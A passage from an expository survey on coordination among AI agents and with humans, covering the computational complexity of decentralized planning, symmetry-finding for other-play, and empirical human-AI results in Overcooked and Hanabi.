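The agents can guarantee that they lose nothing if and only if the whole board can be tiled. A single agent who knew both squares could choose two tiles that fit each other. But two agents who each know only their own square must give answers that fit for every pair they might receive, so their policies must describe a complete tiling.

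The third step keeps the task small. Storing both locations on the million-square board would take about a trillion states, so the environment stores only one random bit of each and deducts a point if an agent repeats that bit incorrectly. An agent doesn't know which of its bits the environment will check, so it risks losing a point if it misreports any of them. The whole task takes 44 steps.

### Approximate plans and endless tasks

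In the tiling task, a perfect plan is hard to find, but a nearly perfect one is easy. Two agents who always name tile-0 and repeat their locations correctly can lose a point only if their squares are next to each other. On the million-square board, they lose at most about two millionths of a point on average.

Other tasks are hard even to approximate. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) models agents using multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a checker questions several partners who can't communicate with each other. It shows that accepting approximate solutions does not lower certain complexity bounds on coordination. Finding an approximately optimal plan for two agents with separate observations is still NEXP-hard.

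These protocols extend the interactive proofs that Juba and Sudan used, which cover only problems in PSPACE. With two partners, a checker can compare their separate answers, which is enough to verify claims about any problem in NEXP. The partners can convince the checker of a true claim but will usually fail to convince it of a false one. If convincing the checker earns a point, even a rough estimate of the best possible payoff reveals whether the claim is true.

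If a task goes on forever, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given payoff. Bernstein and colleagues take this from a 1999 result by Madani, Hanks and Condon about a single agent with partial observations. The result also applies to two agents, because a single-agent task can be treated as a two-agent task in which the second agent has no influence.

Discounting later rewards makes approximation possible in principle, because a planner can ignore steps that are far enough away. But the finite problem that remains may still have very many steps.

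### Responding to a partner

An agent that knows its partner's fixed policy can treat the partner as part of the environment, which makes the task a single-agent problem whose state includes the partner's memory. If that memory is small, the problem is in P when the agent can see the whole state and in PSPACE when it can't. In the worst case, coordinating with a known partner is therefore probably much easier than designing a team.

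In repeated games, researchers often model a partner as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, an action for each state, and a rule for changing state after each round. Grim trigger, for example, needs two states, one for cooperating until the other player defects and one for defecting from then on. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, shows that finding a best response to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is difficult otherwise. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of partners, so ten partners with ten states each have ten billion combined states.

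The problem also becomes harder if the player doesn't know which automaton its partner is using. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, shows that in this case no polynomial-time algorithm can, in general, find a best response or check whether a given automaton is one. Polynomial time is enough if the number of automata the partner might be using is known in advance.

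The difficulty can arise even in the earlier game with a safe option, where the partner's action b3 gives a payoff of 1 whatever the player does, and matching a1 with b1 gives 2. Suppose every possible partner plays b3 for 50 rounds. Each partner then switches to b1 forever if the player has met a particular condition, such as having played a1 in round 4, a2 in round 7, or a1 in round 9. Otherwise it keeps playing b3.

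The partners all behave alike until it is too late for the player to change its choices, so the player can't tailor them to the partner it has. If all the partners are equally likely, the player's best long-run average payoff is 1 plus the largest share of the conditions that one sequence of choices can meet. Deciding whether some sequence meets them all is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Finding a best response is therefore NP-hard, even when the players share their payoffs. Each partner needs only about 100 states, but there are about 10¹⁵ sequences to consider.

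These partners are contrived, and a designer can reasonably expect simpler ones. For example, if each partner only ever pulls one lever, the best response is easy to compute however many partners there are.

### Partners with no computable best response

Every finite automaton has a best response that is also a finite automaton. But Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that there may be no automaton that can find it. They therefore consider all strategies that a computer program can follow. In a large class of discounted repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, they find computable strategies to which no program can play a best response.

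Dargaj and Simonsen (2023), in *A complete characterization of infinitely repeated two-player games having computable strategies*, identify the games in which this can happen when players care about their long-run average payoff. Sharing payoffs does not prevent it. In the game with a safe option, a partner could do the following:

1. In odd rounds, the partner plays b3, and the player's action counts as the answer to a question. The kth question is to name an action other than the one program k outputs when its input is the number k. If program k never outputs an action, either answer is right.
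2. In even rounds, the partner plays b1 unless it has found a wrong answer. To look for one, it runs more of the programs, for longer, as the game goes on.
3. Once it finds a wrong answer, it plays b3 forever.

A player who got every answer right could average 1.5, earning 1 in odd rounds and 2 in even ones. If the player is a program, its answers are computable, so some program e outputs its kth answer when given k. Given e, program e outputs the player's answer to question e, which is the answer the player was supposed to avoid. The partner eventually finds this mistake, and the player's long-run average falls to 1.

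This partner is computable, unlike some of the partners in Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem. It also shows why the Bayesian players discussed earlier needed a reflective oracle to find their best responses.

The loss is less serious if the player discounts later rounds. A program can store the right answers to the first thousand questions and delay its first mistake until the remaining rounds hardly matter. A program with a longer list can always do slightly better, so no program is best, but some come as close to the optimum as the player likes.

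A rational partner would also probably not behave this way. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) argues that such a strategy matters only if it belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies remain best responses to each other after every history. The partner above plays b3 in every odd round, although both players would gain if it matched a predictable answer.

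### Finding the symmetries

Other-play requires a list of a problem's symmetries, which may be hard to find. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relates the task of finding them to graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. No known algorithm recognizes isomorphic graphs in polynomial time, but most researchers doubt that the problem is NP-hard. The best known algorithm takes only slightly more than polynomial time.

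Tewolde and colleagues turn a graph into a game in which two players each choose a point. The payoffs depend on whether they choose the same point, two points joined by a line, or two unjoined points. With five points in a ring, for example, the players might each earn 2 for the same point, 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The symmetries of this game that don't swap the players are the ring's ten rotations and reflections. In general, finding all the symmetries of a game is as hard as graph isomorphism, even with two players who always receive the same payoff.

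The result also applies to Dec-POMDPs, because a game of this kind is a Dec-POMDP with one state and one step. For longer tasks, Treutlein and colleagues based their definition of an isomorphism on one that Kang and Kim published in 2012. A planner can find a problem's symmetries, which are isomorphisms from the problem to itself, by representing the whole problem as a graph and looking for the graph's symmetries.

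An algorithm doesn't need to list every symmetry. With nine identical levers, for example, it can list only the eight swaps of neighbouring levers, because combining and repeating them produces every possible shuffle. Tewolde and colleagues give polynomial-time methods for some cases, such as games where every player has only a few actions. These methods take the full payoff table as input, and that table grows exponentially with the number of players.

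In practice, finding symmetries is often manageable. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) prove in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that the single-agent version is equivalent to graph isomorphism, and they solve it with an existing graph program. *Exploiting Symmetries in POMDPs for Point-Based Algorithms* reports that symmetries were quick to find in its experiments with partial observations because the graphs had relatively few edges.

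But these methods need a graph small enough to process, and a short set of rules can describe an enormous number of states. Forty yes-or-no facts, for example, allow about a trillion states. Shleyfman and Jonsson (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing Symmetries in Finite-Domain Planning*, distinguish symmetries in the structure of a task's description from symmetries of its full set of states. Finding the first kind is equivalent to graph isomorphism. Deciding whether a symmetry of the second kind takes one given state to another is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as solving the planning task.

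The colour symmetries of Hanabi are easy to see from the rules, but a designer may miss less obvious ones. *Expected Return Symmetries* treats how to find symmetries in Dec-POMDPs efficiently and automatically as a separate problem. Its learned relabellings are one attempt to avoid an exact search.

### Equilibria that respect the symmetries

Players who have a list of symmetries still need to find an equilibrium that treats symmetric options alike. If they share payoffs and have the full payoff table, they can easily find some equilibrium by looking for the highest payoff, but that equilibrium may favour one of several symmetric options.

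Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries is complete for the class CLS. Roughly, these are the problems that gradient descent can solve by making small improvements until no small change helps. This is reassuring for designers who train agents with gradients, but the equilibrium they reach may not be the best one.

In an example from the paper, two players score 12 if they match on yellow, blue or green, and 10 if they match on red. A player who respects the symmetries chooses red with probability r and splits the rest equally among the other three. If both players do this, the expected payoff is

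10r² + 4(1 − r)²

The best choice is r = 1, which earns 10. But the slope is 28r − 8, so small improvements lead to red only if r starts above 2/7, or about 0.286. Players who start by choosing all four colours equally often have r = 0.25, so they end up choosing among the other three and earn an average of 4.

Two designers could use the same method and still reach incompatible equilibria if their agents started from different policies. If one agent always chooses red and the other never does, they earn 0. More computation would solve this problem because both designers could compare the two equilibria and choose red.

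The search is easier when many symmetries leave only a few groups of interchangeable options. The colour game has two such groups. If the number of groups has a fixed limit, Tewolde and colleagues can find a suitable equilibrium in polynomial time. In two-player zero-sum games, they can do so without identifying the symmetries, because any average of equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy. In coordination games, however, players who average "always pull left" and "always pull right" match only half the time.

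### When more computation would help

These hardness results concern the worst case, and real tasks may be much easier. If two agents can share all their observations at every step, for example, a planner can treat them as one agent. The complexity of finite tasks also drops from NEXP to NP if the agents affect each other only through their shared reward. But if each agent earns its own part of the reward and the agents' actions can still affect each other's situation, the problem remains NEXP-complete.

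Agents can also do well without a proof that their policy is optimal. Forkel and colleagues' agents came close to a perfect score in Hanabi, where checking every joint policy is infeasible.

More computation helps most when there is only one best solution and the difficulty is finding it. Suppose the tiling task has two tile types and neighbouring squares must differ. With tile-0 fixed in the corner, only one chessboard pattern works, so two designers who each solve the problem will build compatible agents.

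With a third tile type, that is no longer true. A chessboard of types 0 and 1 works as well as one of types 0 and 2. If the designers choose different patterns, their agents will sometimes name different tiles for the same square. With unlimited computation, each designer could find every valid tiling, but if types 1 and 2 have no shared names, neither could compute which of these two patterns the other had chosen.

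The game with ten identical levers requires almost no computation, and strangers still match only one time in ten.

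## Compatibility with humans as an alternative goal

Strangers do badly at picking the same lever from a set of identical, unnamed ones because nothing favours one lever over another. But people usually share names for things and many conventions, and a designer can observe how they play. Coordinating with people is therefore a narrower goal than coordinating with anyone, and in several ways a clearer one.

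### What the goal requires

Let H be the distribution of policies in an actual group of people, such as the regular players of a game. The designer looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[J(π, h)]

where h is the policy of a person drawn from H. The natural standard of comparison is E[J(h, h′)], the average score of two people drawn from the same group.

This is the Bayesian objective described earlier, but the designer can now estimate the prior because it describes a population that exists. In Schelling's coin question, for example, an agent that always names heads would match a person 86 per cent of the time, while two people would match each other about 75 per cent of the time. A designer can build this agent by counting people's answers, without a theory of why heads stands out. An agent can therefore match people more often than they match each other, because it can always choose the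 majority answer.

Observing people can also settle questions that the label-free approach leaves open. In the two-stage lever game, "repeat" and "switch" are equally good after a match, but recordings of people playing it would show which they prefer. Hu and colleagues point out that if designers could predict people accurately, they would only need to learn a best response.

Designers can measure success too, but a comparison is fair only if the people in the human teams are similar to those in the tests with AI. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes an experiment with a suitable design, in which 96 people played with each other in groups of three and 24 others took part in the human-AI test. The researchers balanced both samples by sex and age.

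### Overcooked with a model of people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study coordination between humans and AI. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup for 20 points. The game has five kitchens that create different problems. In one, for example, the cooks can block each other because the walkway is a narrow ring.

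For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They split the recordings into two sets and trained one model on each to imitate the players. One model served as a training partner for an agent, and the other stood in for people in the first tests. Agents trained by self-play or in a population of other agents did very well with their usual partners, but with the simulated person they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

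The researchers then paired 60 people with the agents, and each person played with only one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, it scored significantly higher with people than people had scored with each other.

Its lead was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In one kitchen, for example, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots. They waited there for the human to collect a soup while the human was filling the other pot.

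### Overcooked without human data

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation for their result. Each of their self-play agents had trained in a single kitchen, and an agent trained in many might learn more general ways to coordinate. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, leaving out the five standard ones, and used no human data.

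The researchers then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two standard kitchens. With these people, the agents trained in random kitchens scored significantly more than agents trained by fictitious co-play, which pairs an agent with many self-play agents taken from different stages of training. They scored less than agents trained with E3T, which adds randomness to the partner's actions and learns to predict them. The agents from both of these other methods had trained in the test kitchens. People still preferred the agents trained in random kitchens, which collided with them least often.

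Training in varied environments does not always stop agents from forming private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained as in the 2025 study coped well with new goal positions but not with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the paper's own method.

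That method trains several self-play agents in varied kitchens, saves copies from early, middle and late in their training, and trains a new agent with all the copies as partners. The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to predict its partner's moves to some extent. In a test with 73 people in the same two kitchens, it scored significantly higher than five other methods, including the 2025 one. The test did not include E3T, so it doesn't show which of the two is better with people.

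These results show progress among AI methods, but the goal also requires comparing them with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) made this comparison with 25 users in the ring-shaped kitchen. Users averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the paper's own agent, CoMeDi, did better (p = 0.045). This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small kitchen and is close to the usual threshold for significance.

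### Hanabi with people and their substitutes

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and the self-play agent 9.15. Teams lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three, although its training included no human games.

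*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared agents with human experts who each had more than 500 hours of play. The players did not know who was an expert and who was an AI. Two agents trained with human data outscored the experts when paired with a diverse range of strangers. When the partners were also experts, the human experts did clearly better than the agents, although these groups were small. Whether an agent meets the human standard may therefore depend on which humans are in the comparison.

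Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made such tests cheaper by replacing the people with AI agents. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, trained agents to imitate the play, then improved the agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. In unseen two-player games, these "human proxies" picked the same action as the human 63 per cent of the time.

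Researchers who enter the challenge can train their agents on only 3,079 of the games. The agents then play 1,000 games with the proxies, and a team that loses all its lives scores zero. The table gives average scores with the proxies.

| Agent | Hanabi games by humans used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | full collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Best response to an imitation model | full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
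| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitation model | released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then penalized self-play | released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions in its prompt | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Imitation only | released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

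Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a simpler, known policy had produced them, which leaves little room for private codes. With two players, it did better than any method that used only the released games. The best response trained on the full collection did better still, coming within 0.2 points of the proxies' own score.

The imitation-only agent predicted human moves better than any other entrant but scored worst, probably because it handled unfamiliar positions badly. Language models learn many human conventions from text, but DeepSeek-R1 did poorly in two-player games even when its prompt described the relevant conventions. It played only 100 games, and models newer than this early-2025 one may do much better.

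The main uncertainty is how well the proxies represent people. They reproduce some statistics of human play, such as how often players give hints, but Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them with live players. All the games also come from a community that follows the H-group conventions, a set of strategies. A high score therefore shows compatibility with that community, and casual players might play quite differently.

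### How much play an outsider must observe

None of these experiments guarantees that an agent will work with the next person it meets. Loftin and colleagues' *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* examines how many of a group's recorded games an outsider needs to observe to get such a guarantee. It assumes the group is socially intelligent, meaning its members have low external regret with anyone and do well with each other.

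Two players choose among N actions in each of T rounds. Each has a private type, which determines its payoffs. The outsider has K complete recordings of members playing each other, including their types. The outsider aims for low altruistic regret, which is how far its partner's payoff falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is the partner's lowest payoff among the equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

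An outsider that only imitates needs to know what members do after every history it might meet, and there are N^(2k) possible histories of k rounds. Suppose the members open with a k-round code, each history of the code is equally likely, and seeing one gives no clue to the others. An outsider that has seen M of them has to guess when it meets a new one, so it fails with probability

(1 − 1/N^k)(1 − M/N^(2k))

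With ten actions and a three-round code, there are a million such histories. The outsider must have seen about 900,000 of them to keep its risk of failure below 10 per cent. Real conventions are usually more regular, so a Hanabi player who learns what a red hint means can often guess what a blue one means.

If members could respond to any mistake by refusing to cooperate forever, the outsider would have to imitate them perfectly until the end of the game. The number of histories it might need to have seen would then grow exponentially with T. Low external regret rules out this kind of punishment, so the outsider can stop imitating once it has learned enough about what its partner wants. Loftin and colleagues call this approach imitate-then-commit:

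1. For the first S rounds, do what members of the same type did after the same history, or act at random if the recordings don't contain that history.
2. Count how often each pair of actions occurred.
3. Draw one of the partner's actions, with a probability equal to its share of those rounds.
4. Find how often the agent itself took each action when the partner took the one drawn, and act with those frequencies for the rest of the game.

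Suppose the players matched on lever 3 in six of the first ten rounds and on lever 5 in the other four. The agent then picks lever 3 with probability 0.6 or lever 5 with probability 0.4, and plays that lever in every later round. A partner with low regret will learn to match it. If the agent instead made a new random choice each round with the same probabilities, the partner could match it at most 60 per cent of the time on average.

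The partner can always respond to the commitment with the action drawn in step 3, which on average earns it as much as it earned in the first S rounds. A best response earns at least that much. The theorem states that the expected altruistic regret per round is at most

2δ + D + (1 + 2(T − S)/T) ε

where ε and δ are the small errors and failure probabilities allowed in the definition of social intelligence. D is the cost of imperfect imitation:

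D = min{ S, N^(2S+2) × |Θ| × S² × log K / K }

where |Θ| is the number of types. The exponent now contains S instead of T, which is a large improvement if S is much smaller. With two actions, two types and S = 5, about 36 million recordings bring D down to 0.1. The same formula requires more than 10^68 recordings to imitate members throughout a 100-round game.

Thirty-six million games are enough for the guarantee, though fewer may be enough in practice. But thirty-six million is far more than the roughly 148,000 Hanabi games on which the human proxies are based, even though the game it applies to is much simpler than Hanabi.

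The result also depends on strong assumptions. Members must already do well together within the first S rounds, so S has to be large if they take a long time to exchange information. The recordings must include each player's type, but recordings of real people rarely show what they wanted.

The bound also seems to leave out a possible loss. Suppose the players alternate between two levers during the imitation phase and match every time. No single lever would have matched in more than half of those rounds, so the partner could miss S/2 later rounds and still have no regret over the whole game. This loss is small only if S is small relative to T.

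### Differences between people

People differ in skill, taste and culture, so "compatible with humans" is meaningless until a designer specifies which humans. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with AI agents, and these mixed teams generally scored lower than teams made up only of AI agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience of the game.

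*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners had many conventions but all wanted the highest score, so training with them had not prepared it for this player.

Averages can hide such failures. If an agent earns 20 points with 95 per cent of people and nothing with the rest, its average is still 19. A designer can report scores for each group separately, or apply the maximin objective to groups of people instead of to all conceivable partners. Cultural differences are harder to account for because the studies above mostly recruited online workers or hobby players, so their results can't show how the agents would do with people who have other habits.

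A related objection is that a model of the average person may not match any real person. Suppose half of all cooks always walk clockwise round the ring-shaped kitchen and the other half always walk anticlockwise. A model that predicts each choice from the overall frequencies will pick a direction at random every time. It will pick the same direction five times in a row only one time in 16, whereas every real cook always does.

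A better model can avoid this. Loftin and colleagues show that meeting a random member of a population is equivalent, on average, to meeting a single partner with a randomized strategy. In the kitchen, that partner picks a direction at random and keeps to it. An agent trained with such a model can learn to watch the first turn and respond to it.

There is some evidence that agents can estimate a human partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues used their agent's internal state to estimate its partner's skill, after calibrating the estimate on AI partners. The human participants with the highest estimates also reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was loose.

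### People who adapt to the machine

Recordings of people playing together show how people treat each other, but people may treat a machine differently. Çelikok et al. imagine a manager whose AI assistant assigns work without regard to her coworkers' personal constraints, so the coworkers stop mentioning them. People had no reason to withhold their constraints from one another, so the assistant's training data contain no examples of this behavior, and the assistant never learns to ask. Çelikok et al. conclude that imitating human conversation may be the wrong objective for such an assistant.

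Designers can record people working with the current agent and retrain it on that data, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. But people may change their behaviour again when they meet the new version, so the agent partly shapes the behaviour it has to match. This problem affects the imitate-then-commit guarantee less after the first S rounds, because the guarantee then relies only on the partner having low regret with anyone, including a machine.

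Human adaptation can also make a poor agent look good. If an agent insists on one route through the kitchen, people may learn to stay out of its way, and the score may recover even though only the people have adjusted. This is a good reason to ask people about their partner as well as count soups. Jha and colleagues found that the two measures can rank agents differently, since people preferred the agents that scored lower than E3T.

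Recorded play may also be a poor standard because people make mistakes. That is a strong reason not to copy them, but an agent can use the recordings to predict its partner and still choose better actions itself. The agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with a human model did this, and in some kitchens it scored higher with a human partner than two people did together.

### Why general principles are still needed

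A designer can't record people doing a task that nobody has done before, so general methods have to fill this gap, and there is good evidence that they help. Agents trained in random kitchens worked with people in kitchens the agents hadn't seen, and off-belief learning beat every method that had only 1,858 two-player games to learn from. But the results of general methods vary a great deal. Other-play clearly improved on self-play in the 2020 test with people, yet it averaged only 13.91 with the Hanabi proxies. Its median score was 19, so its main weakness was the number of games that ended in zero.

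Hu and colleagues argue that agents can't be expected to play well with people unless they can also play well with agents from separate training runs, which is called cross-play. Testing cross-play is useful and easy, but good cross-play isn't strictly necessary for success with humans. Two agents that have each learned to let people choose the route and then follow may work very well with people, but if they are paired with each other, both will wait.

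The same example shows why human compatibility does not solve coordination between AI systems. Sometimes it helps, since two agents that have both learned to name heads will always match. But a best response to people need not be a best response to another agent that is also responding to people. Recordings show how people avoid waiting for each other, and an agent that imitated them might learn this too, but an agent trained only to follow people has no reason to learn it.

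Designers could add other AI agents to the population, but they would need to know how those agents behave. In Hu and colleagues' example of rival car makers, each firm can train its cars to suit human drivers, but two cars that would both yield still need a way to decide which goes first.
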